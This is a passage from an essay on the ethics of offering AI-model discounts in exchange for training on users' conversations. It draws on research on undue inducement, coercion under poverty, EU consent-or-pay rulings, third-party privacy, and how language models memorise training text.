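None of this research directly shows whether larger payments lead people to make decisions that are worse for them. The economist Sandro Ambuehl tested this in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*. He offered 671 students at three American universities either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects, including mealworms and mole crickets. Most of them could first choose between a video on why they might want to eat insects and one on why they might not.

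Students offered $30 to eat insects were somewhat more likely to choose the encouraging video than those offered $3 (89 per cent against 81 per cent). Among students who could watch a video, 71 per cent of decisions at $30 were to eat the insects, compared with 38 per cent at $3. As critics of large payments predict, the larger payment made students more likely to look for reasons to say yes.

Ambuehl then had the students view, touch and smell the insects and state the lowest payment they would now accept. If a student had agreed to $30 but now wanted $45, he had made a $15 mistake. About a fifth of decisions in the $3 group were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth in the $30 group. The larger payment changed more decisions but made students less likely to regret them, because it more often compensated for how unpleasant the insects turned out to be.

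This comparison does not settle the matter, since a regulator might care much more about the students who lost than about those who gained. Let *G* be the total gains at a given payment, *L* the total losses and *α* the weight on losses, between 0 and 1. The regulator should allow the offer if

(1 − *α*) × *G* > *α* × *L*

To justify a cap on payments, a regulator needs a weight on losses that is high enough to forbid the $30 offer but low enough to allow the $3 offer. Ambuehl found that forbidding the $30 offer is justified only if *α* is at least 0.915, which means counting a dollar lost as heavily as about eleven dollars gained. Allowing the $3 offer is justified only if *α* is at most 0.183, which means counting a dollar lost as no more than about 22 cents gained. No weight meets both conditions, so a regulator who cares a great deal about losses should forbid both offers, and one who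 cares less should allow the larger one. Ambuehl also made a less favourable calculation, in case the payment or the videos had affected the students' stated prices. In that calculation the $30 offer increased losses as well as gains, but there was still no case for a cap.

His second experiment, with 58 students in Germany, came closer to finding real distortion. They could accept a payment of between 20 and 80 euros to take a 50 per cent risk of losing 100 euros, after getting advice from a "bold" or a "cautious" computer program. With larger payments, more students chose the bold adviser, and they became too optimistic, on average putting the chance of avoiding the loss at 57 per cent when it was 50. Even so, mistaken decisions became only slightly more common, while the gains grew a lot.

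Ambuehl explains these results by noting that payment changes which mistake is worse. Someone offered $3 loses little by refusing, so it makes sense for her to look for reasons to refuse. If she is offered $30, she loses more by wrongly refusing, so it makes sense to look for reasons to accept. A customer who spends less time on Meta's data terms because the discount is large may therefore be acting rationally.

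There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to AI. First, the students found out within a couple of hours what they had agreed to, whereas a contributor may never learn whether a model has reproduced something she typed. Ambuehl tested a delay in a larger version of the second experiment, where students received the payment at once and any loss three months later. He again found no case for a cap, but three months is short compared with how long a company might use someone's data. Second, he measured only whether people were better or worse off by their own standards, so Al and colleagues could accept every result and still object that the money had overridden someone's will.

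### Small rewards for personal data

Experiments on privacy suggest that people often give away personal information for very little. Researchers at MIT offered students a free pizza for three friends' email addresses. An overwhelming majority took the pizza, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), where one of the researchers, Susan Athey, is a professor. That result alone does not show how much the pizza mattered, since some students would presumably have given the addresses for nothing.

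A pizza is not an excessive offer, so if it is enough to get people to share information, the size of the data discount probably isn't what makes them careless. They may not mind sharing it, or they may not think about it at all. Most ChatGPT users get no discount for leaving the training setting on. The students also resemble the programmer with the farm app, because they got the pizza while their friends lost some privacy.

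A large discount might even make people more careful. Al and colleagues mention evidence that high payments make people more alert to risk, presumably because they suspect a reason for the generosity. Koplin, Skeggs and Gyngell (2022) note in *Ethics of Buying DNA* that many customers of genetic testing companies wrongly believe that the company will share their results only with them. If companies paid for DNA instead of charging for tests, customers might realise that it was worth money to somebody (one estimate put the price at about 21 dollars). A developer offered a 93 per cent discount could likewise realise that her users' conversations are valuable, but she would not learn from the discount what could go wrong if she shared them.

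There seems to be no published experiment on how much people would have to be paid to let a company train on their chatbot conversations. The nearest evidence is Alexandr Wang's vague figure for how many coders chose the contributor tier. If most had, he would probably have said so, which suggests that many coders can resist even this discount, though these may be the ones who can afford the full price. A provider could learn much more by copying Halpern's method. It would offer new customers different discounts at random, ask them how risky they think training is and what they earn, and see whether perceived risk matters less as the discount grows.

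### How the conditions apply to the farm app

Emanuel's reassurance does not apply to pay-with-data pricing, because usually no committee has ruled out unreasonable risks beforehand. The offers are not necessarily dangerous, but somebody has to judge the risk of each kind of conversation separately.

A review committee asks whether it would be reasonable to take part in a study without payment, and that is a good first test here too. Most routine questions would be reasonable to share for training without a discount. An asylum seeker's account of how she escaped from her country may well not be, and then a discount of any size would be a poor reason to share it. Clinical researchers can exclude people for whom a trial would be unusually risky. The nearest equivalent on the contributor tier is the ban on personal information, which leaves developers to notice the risk themselves.

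The programmer is clearly offered something valuable, which meets one condition, but it is doubtful that the offer is excessive. The saving is enormous as a percentage but small in cash. GPT-5.6 Luna, which by default would keep the conversations out of training, costs only $2.00 a month more than the contributor tier. If Luna is good enough, she could easily refuse Meta's discount. If it handles the farmers' language badly, she may have no real alternative, and the $15.55 saving could be hard to turn down for an app that earns nothing.

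Her choice of the contributor tier does not show poor judgment either. She might have read the terms, built a filter for names and sensibly concluded that questions about locusts were safe to share. If she never read the terms, she judged badly, but she might have skipped the standard tier's terms too. The discount distorted her judgment only if she would have taken more care with a smaller discount.

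As for serious harm, the programmer takes on some legal risk along with the discount. A lawsuit could ruin her but is unlikely. The privacy risk falls mainly on the farmers, but Emanuel's definition concerns harm to the person who accepts the offer, and Meta has offered the farmers nothing. If a model later repeats what a farmer said about his debts, the programmer and Meta may each have wronged him, but neither has unduly induced him.

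An undue inducement is more likely when the person who receives the discount is also the one whose secrets are shared. Suppose a contributor with little money talks to the model about her depression. She saves money every month, but any harm might come years later, if an employer or relative sees something a model has reproduced from her conversations. Wertheimer calls giving too much weight to short-term gains and too little to long-term harms "myopia", and counts it among the distortions that make an inducement undue. Her case could meet all four of Emanuel's conditions if the discount led her to overlook the danger, but people also confide in chatbots without a discount.

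## Does poverty leave a free choice?

A programmer can read all of Meta's terms, judge the risks correctly and still take the contributor tier because she cannot afford the standard one. She may have no other acceptable option, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes her choice less voluntary.

### Wertheimer's baseline test

Wertheimer holds that a proposal coerces a person only if refusing it would leave her below a baseline she is entitled to. Suppose a doctor in private practice tells a poor, sick patient that he will treat her for $100, a fair fee. She has no right to free care from him, so he has made her an offer. If a doctor in a public hospital that owes her free treatment tells her the same thing, he has made a threat, even if she is just as sick and just as poor.

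Surgery gives some support for the idea that need alone does not make an offer coercive. A patient with gangrene may have to choose between losing her leg and dying. Death is not a reasonable alternative, yet surgeons rightly accept her consent. If consent were always invalid without a reasonable alternative, surgeons could never get valid consent from the people who most need an operation.

The test does not determine what people are entitled to, which is what the two sides in the HIV trials disagreed about.

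### Olsaretti on unacceptable alternatives

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues in *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative, whether or not anybody has wronged them. She is mainly arguing against Robert Nozick, who thought that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily, as long as everyone who narrowed his options acted within their rights.

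She illustrates this with two cities. A woman in a desert city is free to leave, but she stays because she would die on the journey, so she does not stay voluntarily. Another woman lives in a city surrounded by an electrified fence. She could not get out, but she stays voluntarily because the city has everything she wants and she likes it there. Whether a choice is voluntary therefore depends on the reason for it as well as the number of ways out.

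Olsaretti judges whether an alternative is acceptable by how badly a person would fare under it, not by how much they dislike it. For example, economy class is an acceptable alternative to first class for a rich man, even if he cannot bear it.

The surgical patient is a problem for this account, because it implies that she does not consent voluntarily to the amputation. One possible reply is that even if her choice is not voluntary, the surgeon may act on it because the operation is for her own good and she wants it. An AI company can say that its discount is good for the contributor, but it trains on her conversations mainly for its own benefit, so it relies more on the contributor's agreement than the surgeon does on the patient's.

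### Structural coercion

Jill Fisher, an American social scientist who has studied commercial drug trials, uses the term "structural coercion" for the pressure that social and economic conditions put on people deciding whether to join a trial (*Expanding the Frame of "Voluntariness" in Informed Consent*, 2013). Someone without health insurance may enrol because a trial is the only way to see a doctor, and someone without a job may enrol for the money. They can be under this pressure even if the staff who recruit them are kind and scrupulous. Fisher objects that consent procedures miss it because they cover only what happens between the researcher and the volunteer.

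Fisher's "structural coercion" is not coercion as Wertheimer understands it, because nobody has made a threat. It does explain why the same kinds of people keep enrolling in drug trials, which Wertheimer's test does not. But the conditions it describes also affect a poor person's decision to work nights or rent a damp flat. If they made consent to a drug trial invalid, they would make those agreements invalid too, and it is hard to see how that would help the person. Fisher's idea seems more useful for asking who is responsible for the conditions than for deciding whether a particular agreement is valid.

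### What the Kenyan volunteers said

The Kenyan malaria trial is a good test of these accounts, because the volunteers had little money and researchers asked them about it at length. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers in Kilifi, on the coast, injected 161 healthy adults with malaria parasites to study their immune responses. Volunteers lived in a university guesthouse for up to 25 days while staff took repeated blood samples and treated those who fell ill. The researchers paid the $20 a day in a lump sum at the end, and based the rate on minimum wage guidance and on what community representatives received for residential training.

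*Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* draws on social scientists' conversations with volunteers, some during the stay and others as much as 18 months later. One woman was grateful for the payment because she could not have earned it at home, and asked "where would I have gotten the money from?" A man who wanted to join another study said "here we are jobless". Asked whether the sum was enough, he compared it to a wage already fixed by an employer. The researchers had told him that joining and leaving were both voluntary, so he saw nothing to object to. He was free to refuse the offer but did not think he could bargain over it, and a contributor who accepts Meta's standard terms is in much the same position.

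The clearest complaints about choice concerned contraception, which the trial required of women who might become pregnant. One woman said she had not taken in this rule before she travelled to Kilifi from Ahero, on the other side of the country. By then, she said, "I had no choice". A staff member described another woman who refused contraception and left, then came back and accepted it because she wanted to be in the study.

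None of these volunteers was coerced on Wertheimer's test, since the researchers did not owe anyone a place in the trial. On Olsaretti's test, the result differs between volunteers. Many had reasons to join besides a lack of work, since volunteers also wanted to help develop a malaria vaccine and saw malaria as a familiar illness that doctors could easily treat. The woman from Ahero is closer to the person in Olsaretti's desert example. She could have gone home, but without the money, after making the journey and arranging to be away.

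No former volunteer regretted taking part, and almost all would have joined a similar study again. This is good evidence that the trial left them better off in their own judgment, but weaker evidence that they had acceptable alternatives, because someone who takes the only job in town may be glad of it for years. Most spent the money on things like school fees, livestock or a small business, then returned to the same economic difficulties. The interviewers worked for the institution that ran the trial, and some volunteers hinted that they did not feel free to say what the payment should have been.

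### The same discount at two incomes

Suppose that the programmer with the farm app earns $100 a month and that another developer, who runs an identical app, earns $5,000. They see the same prices, but the prices take up very different shares of their incomes:

| | Monthly cost | Share of $100 | Share of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tier | $16.75 | 16.8% | 0.3% |
| Contributor tier | $1.20 | 1.2% | 0.02% |
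| Data discount | $15.55 | 15.6% | 0.3% |

Under Wertheimer's test, Meta coerces neither of them, because it owes neither a cheap model. It would be different if Meta had raised the standard price to punish people who refused training, because the "discount" would then be closer to a fee for keeping something they already had. There is little sign of that, since the standard price is about the same as Google's for a similar model.

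Under Olsaretti's test, the richer developer chooses voluntarily, because she can easily afford the standard rate. Whether the programmer does depends on her other options. Switching to GPT-5.6 Luna would take 3.2 per cent of her income, which is probably acceptable if Luna is good enough. If it isn't, her remaining options are paying $16.75 or closing the app. Closing it would disappoint her and the farmers. If the app is a sideline, she could still meet her basic needs, but if she lives on what it earns, she might not be able to.

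Even then she could be choosing voluntarily. She may think her questions about locusts are harmless and be happy for Meta to have them, as the woman behind the fence was happy to stay. On this account, poverty makes her choice involuntary only when it is the reason she agrees. A provider cannot tell from her income or her click on a button why she agreed.

### Is anyone entitled to affordable AI?

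Under Wertheimer's test, Meta's offer would be coercive if the programmer had a right to AI at a price she can afford without supplying training data. A right to affordable access alone would not make the offer coercive, because the contributor tier already gives her that for $1.20. At present it is hard to see why Meta should owe her either kind of access.

Other people can create such a right by requiring her to use AI. If a public school sets homework that pupils can do only with a chatbot, the school owes them access to one, since it owes them an education. If the only version their families can afford trains on what the pupils type, pupils whose families refuse it lose part of the schooling they are owed, and the school is like the public doctor who asks for $100. The school could solve the problem by paying for a version that does not train on pupils' work. The same goes for an employer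 who expects staff to use AI at their own expense. The strongest case would be a benefits office that closed its counter and took claims only through an AI assistant, because claimants could not apply anywhere else.

Competition could put similar pressure on people even if nobody requires them to use AI. If all other programmers use AI, clients will expect the work to take half as long. A programmer who cannot keep up has lost nothing she had a right to, so Wertheimer would still say nobody has coerced her. Olsaretti would say her choice stopped being voluntary once she could no longer make a living without AI.

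A right to affordable access need not mean free access. In *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*, the Meta lawyer Lamb (2025) points out that nobody expects telecoms or broadband companies to give their services away, however essential. He was defending the price of an ad-free Facebook, but his point also applies to AI. It does not settle whether a company may require poor users to hand over their data when they cannot pay with money.

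### European rulings on consent or payment

European regulators have considered that question mostly in cases about advertising. In November 2023 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that they could either agree to personalised adverts or pay a monthly subscription. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) that in most cases consent would not be valid if large platforms offered users only a choice between consenting and paying.

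Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people must be able to refuse consent without suffering for it. The European Data Protection Board reasoned that people who neither consent nor pay lose the service, which can cut them off from friends, job openings or public debate. They have even less freedom if the company dominates its market or if they have spent years building up contacts there. The board was especially wary of companies that attract users with a free service and later ask them to consent or pay, since many of those users may be unable to pay and may by then rely on the service. It warned against turning data protection into "a premium feature reserved for the wealthy or the well-off" and told companies to consider a free version with less intrusive adverts, but it did not ban fees outright or require platforms to be free.

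The board is closer to Olsaretti than to Wertheimer, because it considers how badly a person would fare if she refused. But it is stricter than both in that a company cannot defend its users' consent by pointing to a rival's service, because people's freedom would then depend on what other companies happened to offer. Olsaretti would accept a good enough Luna as the programmer's alternative to Meta, whereas under the board's reasoning Meta would have to provide the alternative itself.

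The opinion is about advertising on large platforms, and its reasoning only partly applies to AI. A Facebook user who leaves cannot take her friends with her, but the programmer can switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of code. Someone who has confided in one chatbot for years might find it harder to switch.

The advertising industry body IAB Europe (2024) argued that the EDPB's opinion contradicted the EU's highest court. In 2023, the court said that people who refuse consent must get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The EDPB read this as permission to charge only in some circumstances. Meta challenged the opinion in court and lost in 2025 because such opinions are not binding.

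In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million in a binding decision under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that restrains the largest technology companies (*Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). The DMA obliges Meta to give people who refuse to have their data combined across services a "less personalised but equivalent alternative". The Commission found that a paid subscription was not equivalent to a free service. The decision covered March to November 2024. In its summary, *Digital Markets Act Data related obligations sub-group to the High-Level Group* (2025), the Commission also cited the imbalance of power and the possible harm to users, which the law firm Taylor Wessing says included social isolation as well as the fee.

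A critical commentary, *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?*, summarizes the rule as meaning that if Meta offers a free service to anyone in the EU, it cannot charge for the version that uses less of their data. The DMA allows the version that uses less data to be worse where that results directly from having less data, but the Commission treated a subscription fee as a condition of access rather than as a loss of quality.

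Lamb replied that the Commission had ignored the 2023 judgment and that Meta deserved fair payment for its services. He also said that the free "less personalised" adverts Meta had introduced in November 2024 worked badly. They used almost 90 per cent less data, but users closed adverts as irrelevant or repetitive far more often, and advertisers made 70 per cent fewer conversions (such as sales) on Meta's own sites. The company's early figures suggest that this alternative is costly for Meta, but they don't show that users were free to refuse before Meta introduced it.

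In *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), the Commission announced that from January 2026 Meta would let users choose between full personalisation and adverts based on less of their data. The consumer organisation BEUC objected in *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) that users had to choose adverts over a subscription before they saw the less personalised option, and that people who took it had to sit through ad breaks. BEUC argued that having less data is no reason to interrupt people. If BEUC is right, Meta had replaced a fee with a demand on users' time, which at least does not fall harder on the poor.

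In November 2026 Laila Medina, an adviser to the EU's highest court, proposed in a pending case that personal data can count as payment under consumer law. Her opinion, which the court published with the release *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026), concerns Facebook's old slogan that it "is and remains free". If the judges agree, a company could not call a consumer service free while requiring users to hand over data for commercial use. That would probably rule out the word "free" for consumer chatbots with compulsory training, but a chatbot that lets users switch training off might still be described that way. The EDPB says that personal data is not a commodity to trade. The two positions are compatible, since a court can recognise that people pay with data without approving of the exchange.

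None of these rulings decides whether a company may charge people to stay out of AI training. In May 2025 the EDPB asked the European Commission whether it would examine Meta's use of personal data for AI training under the same article of the DMA. The Commission suggested the question as an interesting topic for a future meeting.

### Iris scans in Brazil and Kenya

Brazilian and Kenyan authorities have both dealt with a project that pays people for data. World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises to prove that they are human and rewards them with cryptocurrency. Tools for Humanity is the company behind the scans.

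In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Tools for Humanity to stop paying for scans. Brazilian law requires consent to be free and, for sensitive data such as biometrics, also specific. The ANPD reasoned that payment could interfere with a person's free decision, especially if she was vulnerable and so more likely to be swayed. It was also concerned that people could not undo the collection by withdrawing consent. Tools for Humanity said it complied with Brazilian law. It appealed, but the ANPD kept the ban in place.

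Kenyans queued for scans in 2023, when the reward was worth about 7,000 shillings, or roughly $50. The government suspended the project that August. In May 2025, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, the High Court held that the companies had collected biometric data without properly assessing the risks and without valid consent. The consent was invalid, it found, because the companies had induced people to agree by offering cryptocurrency. The court ordered them to delete the data within seven days. The project's developers had maintained that their technology protected users' privacy.

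Wertheimer would find no coercion in either country, because anyone who declined the scan was as well off as before. That is the main difference from the European cases, where a user who refused had to pay or lose her existing account. The Brazilian and Kenyan authorities objected to the influence of the money itself, which is closer to the worry about irresistible offers. Their reasoning could also apply to the contributor tier, because a $15.55 discount leaves the programmer with as much cash as a $15.55 payment would. But the ANPD gave weight to the permanence of iris data, which identifies someone for life, whereas most questions about crops do not identify anyone.

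### Does removing the option help?

Defenders of pay-with-data pricing can grant that poor users lack acceptable alternatives and still oppose a ban. Before she signed up, the programmer could have paid $16.75, tried Luna or closed the app, and she preferred the contributor tier to all of these. If a regulator abolished that tier, she would have only the options she had already turned down, and her income would still be $100 a month. Likewise, if a committee had stopped payment in Kilifi, that would not have given anyone a job.

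This argument is hard to answer as long as the other options stay the same, but a regulator can sometimes change them. Meta began to offer less personalised adverts for free because the Commission demanded it. Google gave developers in Europe the data terms of its paid service even when they paid nothing. In both cases people gained an option that they previously had to pay for. Companies can also react by raising prices or leaving, and Lamb warned that the Commission was imposing a "potentially unviable" business model. Meta stayed in Europe, which is a rich market, but it might not make the same effort for customers who bring in $1.20 a month, particularly as it has to pay for the computing behind every request.

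An extra option may not always help. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982) that new options can bring new pressures. If most freelance programmers take the contributor tier, they can charge clients less, and clients will come to expect those prices. A programmer who would rather keep her conversations private may then lose work she would have had if nobody could sell theirs. How often this happens is an empirical question, and at $15.55 a month the effect on prices may be slight.

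If the defenders are right, a lack of acceptable alternatives is a reason to add options and seldom a reason to remove one. That makes the Brazilian order the hardest of these decisions to justify, because it stopped the payments without giving poor people anything else. The ANPD could answer that irreversible decisions are different, and that training is also hard to reverse. The European approach, which makes the company offer another option, is much easier to justify.

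The argument shows that the programmer is better off with the offer than without it. That would be equally true if Meta had offered her a discount of only $5, so the argument does not show that her agreement settles every complaint she might have.

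## What one person's consent cannot cover

The programmer with the farm app can agree to Meta's terms for herself, but the farmers wrote most of what she sends, and some of them mention neighbours and relatives who have never heard of her. Neither she nor Meta knows how the company will use its models in ten years. If she or a farmer later objects, Meta can delete the stored conversation but cannot easily remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

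### What people tell chatbots about others

Some of the best evidence on what people tell chatbots comes from a bargain much like the contributor tier. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for agreeing to share what they typed. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 of its English conversations. Detection software found personal details, mostly names of people and organisations, in more than 70 per cent of them. Almost 15 per cent touched on sensitive subjects that such software misses, such as drug use or sexual preferences. The first figure overstates the problem, since the software also counted names in made-up stories. WildChat may also have attracted people who wanted to ask about sensitive or forbidden things.

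Many of the details users shared were about other people. One lecturer asked for a recommendation letter and included the student's mark. *IDP-Bench* (2026) mentions a journalist who wanted help with an article and pasted in WhatsApp messages containing other people's information. *WildVis* (2024) describes a user, apparently at an immigration services firm, who disclosed sensitive information about clients. The clients presumably knew that the firm would handle their papers, but not that their details would end up in a public dataset.

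More recent studies cover poorer countries. In February 2026, researchers paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5 per cent of 1.24 million messages. About a quarter of those messages were about work or education, and about 4 per cent were about family and relationships.

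*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 conversations from 1,057 donors. It found personal health data, including details such as diet and sleep habits, in 21 per cent of them, and rated 3.6 per cent as a high or extreme privacy risk. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which seems to draw on the same donations, classed only 5 to 12 per cent of conversations in each country as health-related, so the rate depends heavily on the definition. Both studies used language models to classify the conversations, and people willing to sell their chat history may not be typical.

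*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* found that between 46 and 64 per cent of health conversations were about the user's own health. In Nigeria, 11 per cent of women's health conversations and 1 per cent of men's were about a dependant. In India, the figure was 3 per cent for both. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev et al., 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot. Of those about symptoms or particular conditions, one in seven was on behalf of someone else, such as a child, parent or partner.

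Requiring consent from everybody a user mentions would be unreasonable. A mother does not ask her son's permission before describing his rash to a doctor, and a rule that stopped her from describing it to a chatbot would do the most harm where doctors are scarce. Zaman and Hoque draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argues that moving information beyond the social context it belongs to violates privacy. On that view, the mother may well be entitled to ask about the rash, but training on her question needs a separate justification, because Meta can answer it without keeping the conversation for a future model.

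### Consent on behalf of end users

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of how AI assistants involve people besides their main user. It defines a "non-user" as someone who does not operate the assistant but is still affected, for instance because his information enters it. A neighbour whose debts a farmer mentions is a non-user of the farm app. The farmer is an end user, so he could at least learn about the arrangement with Meta, though probably only by reading the programmer's privacy policy.

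Under the terms ConductAtlas tracks, the programmer has promised Meta that she holds all the rights data protection law requires for submitting the farmers' messages. That promise makes her responsible if something is wrong, but it doesn't inform the farmers or give them a choice.

Medicine lets one person consent for another in a few situations. A parent decides for a young child, and a relative may decide for an unconscious patient. Both are supposed to act in the patient's interest. The farmers, however, are competent adults who can decide for themselves, and the programmer has a conflict of interest because consenting for them saves the programmer $15.55 a month.

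Many of the farmers would probably agree if she asked, since the discount helps to keep the app running, but that doesn't let her presume their consent. Doctors presume consent in an emergency because they can't ask the patient, whereas she could put a sentence about training on the app's first screen. If she leaves it out because she fears that some farmers would refuse, she can't also claim that all of them would have agreed.

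### How one person's data reveals another's

Someone can lose privacy even if nobody mentions her in a chat, because people who live alike tend to have similar incomes, illnesses and opinions. When one person's data affects what others can learn about someone else, economists call it a data externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) argues that these externalities lower the price of data and lead people to share too much of it.

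A simplified version of their model shows how. Suppose two neighbouring farmers have incomes with correlation *r*, and a company learns the first farmer's income exactly. Measure both incomes from their averages, in units that give each a variance of 1. If the first income is *x*, the company's best estimate of the second is *r* × *x* (assuming that the incomes follow a joint normal distribution, as in the model). The average squared error of its estimate falls from 1 to 1 − *r*², so

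share of the second farmer's variance revealed = *r*²

If *r* = 0.8, the company learns 64 per cent of what it could learn about the second farmer's income, leaving her only 36 per cent to protect or sell.

Suppose the first farmer would give up his privacy for $1, the second would want $10 for hers, and full information about either of them is worth $2 to the company. The company can buy the first farmer's data for $1, and both parties will be happy with the deal. But the second farmer loses $6.40 worth of privacy, although she agreed to nothing and received nothing. She would now accept $3.60 for the rest, but the company won't pay that because the remaining information is worth only $0.72 to it. Altogether, the company gains information worth $3.28 and the farmers lose privacy worth $7.40.

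Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which two people's data are almost perfectly correlated. Each person's data then reveals almost everything about the other, so neither has much reason to withhold their own, and the company can buy both people's data for almost nothing. When people in experiments give away personal information for a pizza, the low price may mean that they care little about privacy, but it could also mean that they think others have already revealed the information. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, competition between companies does not correct the price and can make matters worse.

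The best outcome in their model usually still involves a good deal of sharing, but people whose data reveals too much about others who value privacy highly do not share theirs. One person's disclosure can also help others. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) models a firm that passes information about a customer to a second seller, such as an insurer. If the insurer learns that people like her will not pay a high premium, it may lower the price for similar customers, who gain from a disclosure they had no part in. Others who already had a low price may lose it. In Sun's model, letting each customer decide whether a seller may use somebody else's record to set her price works better than either a ban or no rules.

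Both models fit insurers and advertisers better than AI training. Meta wants its AI to write good code and answer questions about locusts, and has no obvious need to estimate a particular farmer's income. Its discount of about 1.6 cents per conversation is low, as Acemoglu and colleagues would predict, but the simpler explanation is that one conversation isn't worth much. The externality matters more if somebody uses the trained model or the stored conversations to make guesses about people.

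### Uses nobody can foresee

Companies have already used chats in ways that surprised the people who wrote them. King and colleagues recount that OpenAI let search engines index conversations users had shared by link, then removed the feature after a public backlash. Zaman and Garimella point out that companies also keep logs under court orders and prepare them for advertising. A user who weighed the risk of training might not have thought about either.

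Better models can probably also extract more from old text. Zaman and Garimella removed every message their filter flagged for stating details such as the donor's age, gender or religion. They then used an open model, Llama 3.3, to infer details about the donors from the remaining messages. It correctly identified the country of 95 per cent of the Indian users and 75 per cent of the Nigerians, usually from the first twentieth of their messages. Knowing someone's country is much less revealing than knowing their name, but the filter was supposed to hide both.

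Llama 3.3 misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. It associated technical skill with being male or Western, and often placed Pakistani users in the United States or Britain. If a lender or advertiser relied on wrong guesses like these, it could treat a person unfairly because of a pattern in other people's data.

Medical researchers have long faced a similar difficulty with stored blood and tissue. They often want to use a sample years later for a study nobody had thought of when the donor gave it. Asking every donor again is expensive, and some will have moved or died. Many researchers therefore ask for broad consent, which is permission for a range of future studies described only in general terms. US research rules have explicitly allowed this since 2019, and UK Biobank, which holds samples and health data from half a million volunteers,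 relies on it.

Critics object that nobody can give informed consent to a study that does not exist yet. Defenders of such consent answer that a donor can understand and accept the system that approves studies, even if she cannot know each study in advance. Their answer depends on the system having limits. UK Biobank accepts only health-related research in the public interest and checks each application. Meta's terms for contributors do not place a comparable limit on what the data can be used for, and no outside committee reviews new uses.

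The Havasupai case shows how badly broad permission can go wrong. The Havasupai are a small Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon and have a very high rate of diabetes. In the early 1990s, Arizona State University researchers took blood from members who believed it was for diabetes research. The consent form described a much broader study of the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestral migration from Asia.

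Many members found the research on schizophrenia and inbreeding stigmatising, though none of the studies physically injured anyone. The migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that it originated in the canyon. The lead researcher maintained that the donors had consented to wider research. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay 41 members a total of $700,000 and return the remaining blood. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the consent form covered the later studies.

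The donors had signed a consent form, but they thought they were agreeing to much narrower research. A farmer who types a question about locusts is in a similar position if he thinks that only the app will use it. His case is less serious in one respect, because training a general model does not normally produce published findings about his community. It would be much closer to the Havasupai case if a company searched farmers' conversations for signs of debt or mental illness in their region.

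### How often models memorise their training text

A model has memorised a passage if training has encoded it in the model's parameters, so that the model gives that exact wording an unusually high probability. Other people can then sometimes get the model to reproduce it. In a common test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and see whether it produces the other 50.

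Google's own results are fairly reassuring. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a test on about a million samples of training text. The company's ordinary Gemma models had memorised some passages, though newer versions had memorised less, and a version trained with privacy protections showed no detectable memorisation. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) both report no personal information in the text classified as memorised.

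These tests sampled all kinds of training text, so they reveal little about customers' conversations. A company might use those conversations for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. According to *TRAP* (2026), models memorise more during fine-tuning when the dataset is smaller and when it contains a few unusual records among many easy ones. Messages from farmers who write in a language rare in the rest of the data could be such unusual records. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) warns that speakers of minority languages may be easier to identify for this reason.

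*Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a model fine-tuned on 1,000 service dialogues often reproduced customers' preferences, such as a price range. The model chose from a list of options, which is far easier than writing out a stranger's message.

The risk also depends on how the company uses conversations in training. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a review, reports that models retain text from fine-tuning even after later reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers. It finds minimal evidence that they memorise the data used in the reinforcement learning itself or the data behind the rewards, which typically records which answers people preferred. If Meta used the farmers' conversations only to learn which answers they liked, a model would probably not repeat their words.

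Researchers can mistake a correct guess for memorisation, because some phrases are easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia text from a model's training data with similar text that the model had never seen. When it had to produce ten tokens, the model correctly completed 7.5 per cent of the training passages and about 1.8 per cent of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing.

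But they also found the opposite problem. A model can memorise a passage from a book and give it a probability far too high for guesswork, yet so low that nobody could realistically get the model to produce it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes the related point that a model may have memorised a text even if an attempt to extract it fails.

### Why deleting a chat does not undo training

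When a user deletes a chat, the company can erase the stored record. But if it has already trained a model on the chat, an engineer can't cut the chat out of any single place in the model, because training slightly changed a huge number of values that millions of other examples also changed.

The only sure way to remove a message's influence from a trained model is to retrain the model from scratch without it, which would be far too expensive to do for one request. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The results are hard to verify, because a user who can no longer get the model to repeat her message cannot tell whether the message is gone or just harder to extract.

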